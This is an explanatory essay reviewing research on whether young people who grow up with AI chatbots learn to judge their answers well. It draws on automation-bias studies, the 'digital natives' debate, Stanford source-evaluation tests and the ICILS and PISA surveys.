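# Does growing up with AI assistants produce better calibrated trust in machine outputs?

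## What calibrated trust is and who has grown up with AI

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is, so that a person relies on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The idea developed in research on autopilots and factory controllers. It now matters for AI assistants such as chatbots, whose wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones. Many people expect children who use these assistants from an early age to learn when to believe them. This expectation resembles an older claim about "digital natives", Marc Prensky's 2001 term for people who were supposedly fluent in digital technology because they grew up with it.

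The question matters because many AI safeguards depend on a person, such as a doctor or a benefits officer, noticing when the output is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker observe in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. But in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls it a flawed assumption that human operators will inevitably catch a system's anomalies. If growing up with AI made people better at catching them, oversight would improve by itself as today's teenagers entered work. Otherwise, employers and governments will have to train people to catch anomalies.

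### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

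Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct output. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own checking or contrary evidence. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on a system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers for embezzlement. The system was not an AI, but its users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that the managers had stolen nothing. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty,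 which Lee and See describe, looks more like an omission error. The ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be the better guide. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and forecast how well real applicants had gone on to do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Others saw only their own forecasts and the results, or saw both sets, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform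 were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster.

Some people in a group can over-rely on AI while others under-rely on it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. Participants could look things up elsewhere. Some checked every answer, and others checked none. The average for such a group, or for a generation, could look like moderate, sensible trust even if hardly anyone in it adjusted their trust to each answer.

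### Three users of the same AI

How much a person trusts an AI is a poor guide to the quality of that trust. Discrimination is the difference between how often a person accepts a system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. User B accepts 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. User C accepts half of each.

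| Illustration: 80 right answers, 20 wrong | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| All answers accepted | 94 | 58 | 50 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| Discrimination, in percentage points | 5 | 60 | 0 |

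C is slightly worse than A at telling right answers from wrong ones, though C looks more careful, accepting 50 answers to A's 94. One in five of the answers C accepts is wrong, the same rate as in the AI's output as a whole, so C does no better than someone deciding by coin toss. C accepts eight fewer wrong answers than A but also rejects 36 more right ones.

Of the three, only B's choices depend much on whether the answer is right. B is still not ideal, because B rejects 24 right answers. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if it only means a quick check in a reference book, but it might do more in an emergency ward.

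Counting correct decisions would hide all this. A makes 78 of them (76 right answers accepted and 2 wrong ones rejected), B makes 74, and a person who accepted everything unread would make 80. When a system is mostly right, a reviewer who approves everything scores well but catches no errors, and the score rises as the system improves. A measure of oversight should count how many of the 20 wrong answers the reviewer accepts, and also how many right answers the reviewer rejects.

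The word "calibrated" can mislead, because someone who accepted 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones would match the AI's average reliability perfectly while showing no discrimination. Lee and See address this by separating calibration, the fit between a person's trust and the machine's capability, from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. They add specificity, which is trust in a particular function or at a particular moment rather than in the system as a whole. Discrimination is close to resolution but concerns what people do rather than what they feel. Langer and colleagues approach the same problem with signal detection, a branch of psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. In those terms, A and C differ mostly in readiness, and B differs from both in ability.

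Much of the research does not measure discrimination. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight recorded how often people agreed with the AI and eight recorded how often people switched to its answer. Neither these measures nor ratings of trust show whether people were right to agree or switch. A person who agrees with the AI may simply have reached the same answer alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes. Most of the experiments in the review avoid this problem by asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice.

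People who trust automation more can still be good at detecting its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. The result comes from a single condition, in which the machine's reliability stayed constant, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, it is a reason not to infer who is better calibrated from a survey comparing how much young people and their grandparents trust chatbots.

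### What "familiarity" runs together

Calling a generation "familiar with AI" combines several claims. Age is how old people are at the time of a study, and it is tied to schooling and mental development. Cohort is when they were born. Exposure is how much they have used or encountered AI. Skill at the task is the ability to do the work without the machine, such as reading a scan or solving an equation. Knowledge of AI, or AI literacy, covers how these systems work and fail and how to use and check them, though studies measure it differently.

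Experience with AI, knowledge of a subject and knowledge of how AI works don't always go together. A fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot about chemistry every evening has plenty of experience with AI but might have no way to recognise a wrong answer. A senior chemist who first used the same chatbot last week may see the mistake at once. An engineer who builds language models knows that their output can include fabrications, but could easily miss a made-up chemical reaction.

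Task skill, knowledge of AI and exposure to it should also affect trust differently. Skill lets a person test an answer on its merits, and knowledge of AI gives them a reason to test it and some idea of where to look. Exposure alone does neither, unless people later find out which answers were wrong. Older research on automation gives this distinction some support. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*, concluded that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which a little familiarity with a technology led to overconfidence in it. Skill and AI knowledge look more promising. According to Raees and Papangelis, people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI, especially as the task gets harder, and Yazan and colleagues found that chatbot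 literacy raised accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

In a national survey of US teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, 70% reported using AI for schoolwork, but training in AI literacy lagged behind, according to *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). Teenagers can also be exposed to AI without choosing it, because some AI tools are built into products they already use, such as Google Search, according to the full report on an earlier survey by Common Sense Media (2026).

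### Why one survey cannot separate age from cohort

Suppose researchers test people in 2026 and find that 16-year-olds catch more chatbot errors than 46-year-olds. The gap could be an age effect, in which case the teenagers may lose their advantage as they get older, or a cohort effect, in which case they will keep it. An employer planning for 2045 would want to know which. Adding more people to the same survey would not help, because everyone aged 16 would still have been born around 2010 and everyone aged 46 around 1980.

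Following the same people for many years is only a partial remedy, as the psychologist Julia Rohrer explains in IMPRS LIFE's *LIFE Newsletter Volume 19, No. 1* (2025), because the world changes as they age. Researchers call the influence of the calendar year a period effect. Rohrer simulated data in which an outcome rises by 0.4 points with each year of age, falls by 0.3 with each calendar year and rises by 0.5 with each later year of birth. In a single survey, a person who is one year older was also born one year earlier, so the outcome appears to change by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 points per year of age. A study that tracks the same people finds 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. Neither design recovers the true age effect of 0.4, and the single survey even gets the direction wrong. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, a longer treatment of the problem, concludes that the problem would remain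 even if researchers observed the entire population.

The period effect is likely to be large with AI because the assistants keep changing. Someone in a study that ran from 2023 to 2026 grew three years older while chatbots became far more capable. If that person accepted fewer errors by the end, they might have become better at judging the chatbot's answers, or the chatbot might just have made fewer errors.

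Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that did much to popularise generational labels, now compares generations only when it has data on each at a similar stage of life. That usually takes decades of comparable surveys. No such record exists for chatbots, so nobody knows how 16-year-olds in 1996 would have judged one.

Rohrer notes that researchers can still separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth cohort if they assume something about one of them, for instance that calendar year has no effect, and state the assumption openly. Sudden breaks are also easier to attribute than steady trends. If people born after a certain year departed from the general pattern at every age, the break would point to cohort, as long as the three influences do not interact. Rohrer also suggests studying the underlying causes directly, because age and cohort each combine several of them. Exposure,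 skill and knowledge of AI are such causes, and experimenters can vary them.

### Who has grown up with AI assistants

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A child who was ten then is about fourteen now, and a child born that month has just turned four. Nobody raised with such assistants has built a career yet, so no study can show how well they oversee machines at forty.

Use among children is already common. Nearly two in three US teens and tweens use chatbots, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. But in a national survey of 1,211 young people, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). In June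 2026, Common Sense Media reported that 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds use AI, a figure that includes more than chatbots. In the same survey, more than four in ten children said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

The evidence on calibrated trust therefore comes from earlier technologies, from today's children and young adults, and from experiments on the effects of experience. Studies of computers and the internet can include adults who grew up with them, but a search engine traditionally offered a list of pages to choose from, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer. Tests of today's young people involve machines closer to AI assistants, but mix the effects of youth with those of exposure. Experimenters can separate experience from age and cohort by assigning it at random, but only in small amounts. The laboratory sessions that Dietvorst and colleagues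 ran took about 20 minutes. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have largely neglected how reliance develops over time, and 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an article for the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär calls it an open question how too much and too little trust in AI are spread across the lifespan.

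## The claim about digital natives and the studies that tested it

Researchers have had 25 years to test the claim about digital natives, which concerned computers and the internet. It usually referred to people born between about 1980 and 1994, who are now in their thirties and forties. Many of them are the parents and teachers of children who use AI assistants today.

### What Prensky claimed

In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, Prensky (2001) argued that students had changed so radically that schools no longer suited them. They had spent their whole lives among computers, video games and mobile phones, which made them "native speakers" of a digital language. People who came to the technology later were digital immigrants, who could learn the language but would always keep an accent. Prensky's examples of the accent included printing out emails, telephoning to ask whether an email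 had arrived, and looking for information elsewhere before turning to the internet. Prensky thought the biggest problem in education was that immigrants were trying to teach natives, and wanted faster, less step-by-step lessons that used computer games, which Prensky's own company produced.

Prensky's evidence was indirect. He estimated that the average college graduate had spent more than 10,000 hours playing video games and fewer than 5,000 reading, and inferred that this must have changed how graduates thought. A second article listed experiments in which experience altered the brain. For example, rats in stimulating surroundings grew thicker sensory areas within two weeks, and musicians' cerebellums were 5% larger than non-musicians'. None of these experiments compared people who grew up with computers with people who did not. They also fit poorly with the idea that people who come to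 computers later keep a permanent "accent". Prensky wrote that the brain keeps reorganising itself throughout adult life, in which case a 50-year-old who used a computer every day should change too.

Prensky's claim was mostly about speed and fluency, and had little to do with judging whether information was true. Someone who turns to the internet first is ready to rely on it, but may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Prensky even proposed in a second article, *Digital natives, digital immigrants, part II* (2001), that digital natives had less opportunity than earlier generations to develop the skill of reflection. Later enthusiasts for the idea of digital natives tended to leave that out.

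### How much one generation has in common

The best-known early test of the claim is a review of existing research, *The 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett, Maton and Kervin, 2008). It identified two assumptions behind the claim: that young people have sophisticated skills with information technology, and that their upbringing has given them a distinctive way of learning. It found that the founding texts supported both with anecdotes, appeals to common sense and little data.

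Surveys of students gave a more mixed picture. Among 4,374 students at 13 US institutions, 99.5% used word processors and the same share used email, but only about 21% created their own content or multimedia for the web. In Australian surveys, 21% of university students kept a blog and 21.5% downloaded podcasts. Bennett and colleagues concluded that some young people were highly adept but a significant proportion were not, and suggested there might be as much variation within the generation as between generations.

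That "might" was appropriate because most of the surveys recorded what students owned and did, which is a loose guide to their skill, and a survey of students alone cannot show how they differ from their parents. Some of the figures also dated quickly, such as one Australian survey's finding that only 24% of students used social networking sites.

The second assumption was weaker still. Students were multitasking before the internet, for example by doing homework while watching television, and they change their approach to learning according to what a task seems to require. Short-term memory also grows during childhood, so age alone can make a ten-year-old and an eighteen-year-old from the same "generation" differ a good deal in how they handle information on a screen. *Beyond the 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett and Maton, 2010), a later article by two of the three reviewers, reported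 that newer research had found flaws in the idea of even a single type of highly adept user.

Eszter Hargittai, a sociologist who studies internet use, examined skill more closely in *Digital Na(t)ives?* (2010). She surveyed 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, who were similar in age and nearly all had internet access. The students rated their understanding of 27 internet-related terms from one to five. Hargittai's earlier research had found that such ratings predict people's performance online better than their general opinion of their own skill does.

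The students' scores varied widely, and year of birth could not explain the differences because the students had all grown up in the same period. Students with better-educated parents scored higher, as did men and students who were White or Asian American. These differences remained after Hargittai accounted for the students' access to the internet and their experience with it. The more skilled students also used the web for a wider range of activities.

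Internet skill is just as uneven among older people. In *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, Hargittai, Piper and Morris found considerable variation in skill among older American adults, whereas the label "immigrant" implies that they are all behind. Age is therefore a weaker guide to skill than the labels "native" and "immigrant" suggest.

Paul Kirschner and Pedro De Bruyckere reviewed the evidence again in *The myths of the digital native and the multitasker* (2017). They concluded that growing up with digital technology does not by itself make anyone skilled with information. One study they drew on found that first-year students at the University of Hong Kong used many technologies for entertainment and personal purposes but could not always use them for learning. The students mostly consumed content and seldom made it. The review also rejected the idea that this generation can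 multitask. People who seem to be doing two demanding things at once are switching between them, and their learning suffers.

Their article argues a case without pooling the studies' results or estimating the size of any difference between generations. It is useful because it draws on research from several countries, published after the 2008 review, that pointed to the same conclusion. International tests have since measured teenagers' digital skills more directly and on a larger scale.

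### Why everyday use need not teach judgement

Many of these surveys rely on people's ratings of their own skill, which is a weakness. Khalid Mahmood's 2016 review of 53 studies compared people's ratings of their own information skills with their test results, and concluded that people with weak skills tend to overestimate them. People can also underestimate their skills. When Hargittai and Steven Shafer (2006) watched people carry out tasks online, men and women performed about equally well, but the women rated their own skill lower. Part of the gap between men and women in the Chicago survey might therefore be a difference in confidence.

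Everyday use could well produce confidence without competence, because most of it gives quick feedback on whether an action worked and very little on whether information was true. Bennett and colleagues argued that a young person's skill at looking up "cheats" for a computer game need not have any bearing on assessing a website for a school project. One likely reason is that the player can try the cheat at once and see whether it works. Messaging gives similar feedback, since a message either reaches a friend or does not. But a pupil who copies a false statement from a website into an essay may never find out that it was false, so the search looks like a success. The pupil lacks ground-truth feedback, meaning information that shows, after someone has relied on an answer, whether it was correct.

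Observations of students searching the web fit this explanation. In research that the 2008 review cites, middle-school students often made "hasty, random choices with little thought and evaluation". For *Trust Online* (2010), Hargittai and three colleagues watched 102 college students look for information online. More than a quarter chose a website because the search engine had listed it first. About a tenth remarked on who had written a page or on the author's credentials, but none of them went on to check.

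Preferring the top result is reasonable, because search engines usually rank useful pages highly. But this is trust in the system as a whole, and it doesn't protect students when the top result is wrong. These students had years of experience with search engines, and they seem to have learned from it that the engines generally work.

### How students judge websites

The most extensive tests of young people's judgement online come from a group at Stanford University led by Sam Wineburg, who studies how people learn history. The group, which now works independently as the Digital Inquiry Group, gave students real online material and asked them to judge it and explain their reasons. Its first large study collected 7,804 responses to 56 tasks from students in 12 states, according to Campus Technology's *Digital Natives ‘Easily Duped’ by Information Online* (2016). The students ranged from middle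 school to university and came from both well-resourced and under-resourced schools.

*Evaluating Information* (2016) describes a task in which 203 middle-school students looked at the home page of the magazine *Slate* and decided which items were advertisements. More than three-quarters correctly identified a conventional advertisement and a news story, but more than 80% took a third item for news even though it was labeled "sponsored content".

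In another task, 170 high-school students saw a photograph of misshapen daisies, posted online with the claim that they grew near the Fukushima nuclear plant. The post gave no evidence of where the picture came from. Nearly 40% called the photograph strong evidence about conditions near the plant, and fewer than 20% gave a good answer that questioned the source of the post or the photograph. A quarter rejected the evidence for the poor reason that the picture showed only flowers and no other plants or animals. If the researchers had counted only who accepted and who rejected the evidence, those students would have looked careful.

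A larger study followed between June 2018 and May 2019, with 3,446 high-school students whose backgrounds matched those of US high-school students in general. They had a live internet connection and could look up anything they liked. The group's report, *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2019), gives these results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge an anonymous video said to show voter fraud in the United States | 52% called it strong evidence; three students found that it came from Russia |
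| Tell news from advertising on a home page | Two-thirds could not |
| Judge a website about climate change with ties to the fossil fuel industry | 96% did not consider why the ties might reduce its credibility |
| All six tasks in the study | Fewer than 3% of responses earned full credit |

The video result is the most informative because a short search would have exposed the clip, and almost nobody searched successfully. Students with good search skills by Prensky's standards could have checked the video, but they mostly judged it by watching it.

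These results are limited as evidence about calibrated trust. The video task contained only a bad source, so it cannot show whether the same students would have accepted a good one. Full credit also required a written explanation, and some students may have doubted a source without being able to say why. Most importantly, neither study tested the students' parents or teachers. The results show that growing up online did not make most students good at judging sources, but not whether older people would have done better.

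A smaller study by Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), gives a partial answer. They watched 25 Stanford undergraduates, 10 historians with doctorates and 10 professional fact-checkers evaluate live websites. The undergraduates had grown up with the web, and the historians evaluated sources for a living. Both groups often fell for official-looking logos and domain names because they stayed on a site and read it closely. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site almost immediately and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it, and they reached better conclusions much faster.

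With only 45 participants, the study cannot measure how common each habit is. But it separates different kinds of "familiarity". Neither growing up online nor long training in a related skill was enough. A particular habit of checking distinguished the fact-checkers, and students can learn it, but it has to be taught deliberately.

### From websites to chatbots

The fact-checkers' method is harder to use with a chatbot. Readers can look up who owns a website, but when a chatbot gives an answer without sources, they have to check each statement separately. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) warned that schools risked repeating with AI the mistakes they had made with the internet. Their group's research had shown that young people judge online content by how it looks and sounds. Wineburg and Ziv expected this to be a bigger problem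 with AI, which can make even invented information persuasive.

The group's early findings on chatbots agree with that. In a pilot study described in Education Week (2025), students praised a ChatGPT answer for its detail although it gave no sources. In *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* (October 2026), Wineburg and Ziv told teachers that there was still much about AI their students did not understand. Both articles are opinion pieces and carry less weight than the website studies.

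Rania Abdelghani and colleagues gave 63 French middle-school students science problems to solve with ChatGPT. The students rated 71.4% of its low-quality answers as clear and useful, according to *The AI Confidence Trap*, a summary by AI for Education, a company that trains teachers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) notes that they also often struggled to choose effective prompts or to challenge unsatisfactory answers. Students who reported using and understanding ChatGPT more tended to do worse at both choosing prompts and evaluating answers, so the old gap between confidence and competence appeared here too. The 71.4% figure covers only the low-quality answers, so it doesn't measure how well students could tell good answers from bad ones. Students who called an answer clear also did not necessarily believe it, since a wrong answer can be clear.

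### What is left of the claim

Prensky was right that young people take up new technology sooner. In early 2025, Pew Research Center found that 58% of US adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. Later that year, Pew surveyed 1,458 US teenagers and their parents. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 57% of the teenagers used AI to search for information and 54% used it for help with schoolwork. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) adds that 47% had used chatbots for fun. People who use a tool this much usually learn to operate it with less effort, and a teenager may well be quicker than a grandparent at finding a setting or rewording a request.

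The evidence does not show that older people judge online information better, either. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) found that Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake-news sites during the 2016 US election campaign as the youngest adults did. People may share articles they don't believe, and few people in any age group shared any from these sites. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that older people are more discerning.

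Some researchers have kept a weaker version of Prensky's idea. In *Digital natives: where is the evidence?* (2010), Ellen Helsper and Rebecca Eynon analysed a nationally representative British survey and treated being a digital native as a matter of degree. Generation helped predict who used the internet in advanced ways, but so did education, experience and breadth of use, which in some cases mattered more. Helsper and Eynon concluded that adults could become digital natives by acquiring skills and experience, so a 60-year-old who uses the internet for many purposes may be more of a native than a 16-year-old who uses it for only a few.

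Research on AI gives some support to the weaker claim. *What Undergraduate Students Need to Know and Actually Know About Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who often used chatbots scored higher on a test of knowledge about them. They may have learned from using chatbots, but people who already understand chatbots may also choose to use them more. Many of the undergraduates still overestimated what chatbots could do, particularly in reasoning and counting, though those with more conceptual knowledge overestimated less.

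The evidence therefore supports part of the original claim, that young people tend to adopt technology earlier, use it more and operate it more readily, although anyone with broad experience can gain much of the same fluency. It does not support the idea that this fluency brings good judgement of information, or that a whole generation shares it. Prensky later moved some way towards this view. In *H. Sapiens Digital* (2009), he wrote that the distinction between natives and immigrants would matter less once everyone had grown up with digital technology, and proposed "digital wisdom" as a better goal for people of any age.

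## International tests of teenagers' digital skills

Most research on digital natives covered students in a single country, and much of it relied on students' own accounts of their skill. The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) avoids both limits by giving practical computer tasks to eighth-graders, most of them 13 or 14, in many countries. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a cooperative of national research institutes, carried out the study in 2013, 2018 and 2023. More recently, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading, collected data on how they use AI for schoolwork. Neither study measures calibrated trust, but both bear on whether wider exposure to digital technology has brought the skills people need to check a machine's output.

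### How ICILS tests students

The 2023 round involved 132,998 students in 5,299 schools. Each student worked through two half-hour modules from a set of seven (Fraillon, 2024, *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy*). Every module has a theme, such as planning a class trip or explaining breathing to younger children. It starts with short tasks, most taking less than a minute, and ends with a longer one in which the student makes something, such as a poster or a presentation. Students use a web browser and other ordinary kinds of software but cannot reach the real internet, so everyone works with the same material.

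The IEA set the scale in 2013 so that the average across countries was 500 points and the standard deviation was 100. It divides the scale into levels:

| Level | Score | What students can typically do | Share of students, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 407 or less | Carry out the simplest commands when told exactly how | 24% |
| 1 | 408–492 | Do routine tasks under instruction, such as opening a link or cropping an image | 27% |
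| 2 | 493–576 | Find plainly stated information, make basic edits, tell paid search results from unpaid ones | 34% |
| 3 | 577–661 | Work independently and recognise that an author's expertise and motives affect credibility | 14% |
| 4 | Above 661 | Judge how reliable information is from its content and probable origin | 1% |

About half of the students reached Level 2. The European Union wants fewer than 15% of its eighth-graders to be below that level by 2030. Even in South Korea, which had the highest average score, 27% were below it in 2023. Judging whether a source is credible is mostly a Level 3 or 4 skill, and 15% of students reached those levels.

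In one task in the breathing module, students looking for material came to the website of a company that sells health supplements. They had to say whether its information was reliable and explain why. They earned credit if they mentioned, for example, that the site cited no sources, that its only testimonial was anonymous, or that a seller might exaggerate. On average across countries, 16% of students earned credit, from 1% in Azerbaijan to 50% in South Korea. More students, 32%, gave a good enough answer about an article from an encyclopedia that the public can edit.

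In the same module, 71% of students switched from the presentation program to the browser, and 54% found and opened a presentation file in a folder. They were therefore better at operating the software than at judging what they found with it, although the judging task also required a written explanation, which is harder than clicking on an icon. The 54% is surprisingly low for a generation often assumed to find such tasks easy.

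Like the Stanford group's video task, the supplement task used only an unreliable source, so a student who distrusted every website could have done well on it.

### Ten years of results

Eighth-graders are using digital technology more and more, but their digital literacy scores have not risen to match, according to the IEA (2024). By 2023, three in four used digital devices every day outside school for purposes that had nothing to do with schoolwork, and half had at least five years' experience with them. Yet no country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved, the IEA found. These are the average scores of the countries where they fell, with South Korea for comparison:

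| Country | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 553 | – | 525 |
| Norway | 537 | – | 502 |
| Germany | 523 | 518 | 502 |
| Slovak Republic | 517 | – | 499 |
| Croatia | 512 | – | 487 |
| Slovenia | 511 | – | 483 |
| Denmark | – | 553 | 518 |
| Finland | – | 531 | 507 |
| United States | – | 519 | 482 |
| South Korea | 536 | 542 | 540 |

A dash means there is no comparable result. The US figure for 2023 is less certain than the others because too few of the sampled schools and students took part. Between 2018 and 2023, scores rose by 12 points in Luxembourg and by 30 in Italy, though in 2018 Italy tested its students earlier in the school year. France, Kazakhstan, Portugal and Uruguay showed no clear change.

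In Norway, the share of students at Level 2 or above fell from 76% to 60% in ten years, and in Denmark it fell from 84% to 68% in five. The average for all countries also fell, to 476, but it is a poor measure of the trend because different countries take part each time. The 2023 round included several with very low scores, such as Azerbaijan and Kosovo.

In the United States, a quarter of eighth-graders did not reach even Level 1. Peggy Carr, then commissioner of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), said the study "raises questions about the technological savvy" of so-called digital natives. Carr pointed out in NCES's *U.S. Eighth-Graders’ Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024) that these students were born around the time the iPhone appeared, so people might expect them to find such a test easy.

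ICILS tests that expectation better than a single survey would, because it measures students in the same grade each time, so differences in age cannot explain the falls in scores. The students tested in 2013 were born around 1999, and those tested in 2023 were born around 2009. If growing up with more technology were enough to build these skills, the later group should have done better, other things being equal.

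The later group had also lived through the COVID-19 pandemic, so the falls could be a period effect. In the 2019–20 school year, 68% of students were in schools that had no in-person teaching for eight weeks or more. The closures disrupted learning, but they also gave many students weeks of extra practice with digital tools. Overall, 98% of students had principals who believed that the pandemic had improved students' digital literacy or left it unchanged. The figure was at least 96% in Denmark, Finland and Germany, yet scores fell in all three.

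The pandemic also cannot explain why scores did not rise before it. Fraillon (2024), in *IEA Insider 2024*, notes that there was no evidence of an increase between 2013 and 2018 in the countries that took part both times.

Scores may have fallen even if students did not become worse at judging information. Only 14% of the points in the 2023 test came from finding and evaluating information, while about half came from producing it, for example by laying out a poster. Fraillon does not report separate trends for the two. Students also had to use a computer with a keyboard and mouse, and those who do nearly everything on a phone may have lost practice with files and menus without becoming more gullible. The researchers updated the look of the software for each round, so students are unlikely to have struggled because it seemed old-fashioned.

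ICILS also contains some evidence that exposure helps. In most countries, students with more years of experience with digital devices scored higher, as did students who were more confident about using them. This is hard to interpret because students from better-off families also scored higher, and they may well have had computers earlier. Some experience may also help a beginner a great deal, with further years adding little. Either way, average scores did not rise as technology became a bigger part of teenagers' lives.

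### How 15-year-olds use AI for schoolwork

The IEA finished preparing its 2023 test the month ChatGPT appeared, so the test did not measure how students use AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs PISA and included questions about AI use in the 2025 round. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took that test, and the results were published in September 2026. The OECD reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least once a week to help them learn.

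Students also said how often they used chatbots for more specific tasks: researching a new topic, drafting text for written assignments, and summarising something they had to read. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% never or almost never used AI for any of them, and about one in five used it almost every day.

Students who did not use AI to draft their assignments outperformed those who did. For the three specific tasks, non-users scored about 20 points higher in science on average, which the OECD equates with roughly a year of schooling. After the OECD adjusted for family background, students who used AI more generally "to help me learn" every week scored about the same as non-users. Those who did so nearly every day, or only twice a month or less, scored lower.

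The same gap could arise even if AI had no effect on learning, so it doesn't show that drafting with AI sets a student back a year. In a hypothetical group of 100 students, half score 520 in science and half score 440, and AI changes nobody's score. If 40% of the stronger students avoid drafting with AI but only 20% of the weaker ones do, the 30 students who avoid it average 493 points and the 70 who use it average 474. This 19-point gap comes entirely from weaker students using AI more often.

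PISA tested each student only once, so it cannot show how much of the real gap this explanation accounts for. Family wealth does not explain the gap, because non-users tended to come from poorer families, which would normally lower their scores. Study habits are a more plausible explanation, since students who did not use AI for the specific tasks were readier to seek help than those who used it occasionally. But students who used AI almost every day also reported more curiosity, so they were not simply uninterested in learning. Comparing countries does not settle the question either. Japan and Estonia combine high scores with relatively little use of AI for schoolwork, while Korea and Singapore score just as well or better and have large programmes to promote digital learning.

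The gap matters for trust, though, whether or not AI use caused it. If students who hand over their drafting and research to AI know less science on average, they are probably also less able to catch scientific errors in what it produces. The students who use AI heavily may therefore not be the ones who can check its work.

### Lessons in assessing AI output

About six in ten students in OECD countries said their teachers had set them tasks in which they assessed the quality of AI-generated information. Country averages ranged from 31% to more than 80%. About eight in ten students had done similar tasks about online information in general.

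In PISA 2025, the OECD found that among students who often used AI to help them learn, those whose schools had taught them to assess its output did better in science than those without such teaching. They also scored slightly higher than students who had the same lessons but rarely or never used AI. This is the survey's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that AI use and good judgement can develop together, and it suggests that experience is more useful when someone also teaches students what to look for.

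However, the evidence for that reading is thin. Students from better-off families were more likely to have had these lessons, and they score higher anyway. After the OECD accounted for the backgrounds of students and their schools, it found no link on average between practice in assessing AI output and science scores. Practice in assessing online information in general was associated with higher scores. The OECD suggests that assessing AI output may be harder to teach because students need both general critical skills and some understanding of how AI systems produce information.

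Science scores also may not reflect what students learn from a lesson on assessing AI output. The lesson might make students much better at spotting a chatbot's errors without raising their scores, or a good school might raise their scores without improving how they use chatbots. Experiments that assign such training at random, and then test how people respond to wrong answers, are a better guide to whether it works.

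### Checking sources and evaluating texts

PISA also included questions about how students decide what to believe. In OECD countries, 46% of students said they check the credibility of sources and trust scientific evidence more than common sense. 37% said they check sources but rely on common sense, 11% said they trust scientific evidence without checking sources, and 5% said they do neither. The OECD concludes that over half of students may be vulnerable to misinformation.

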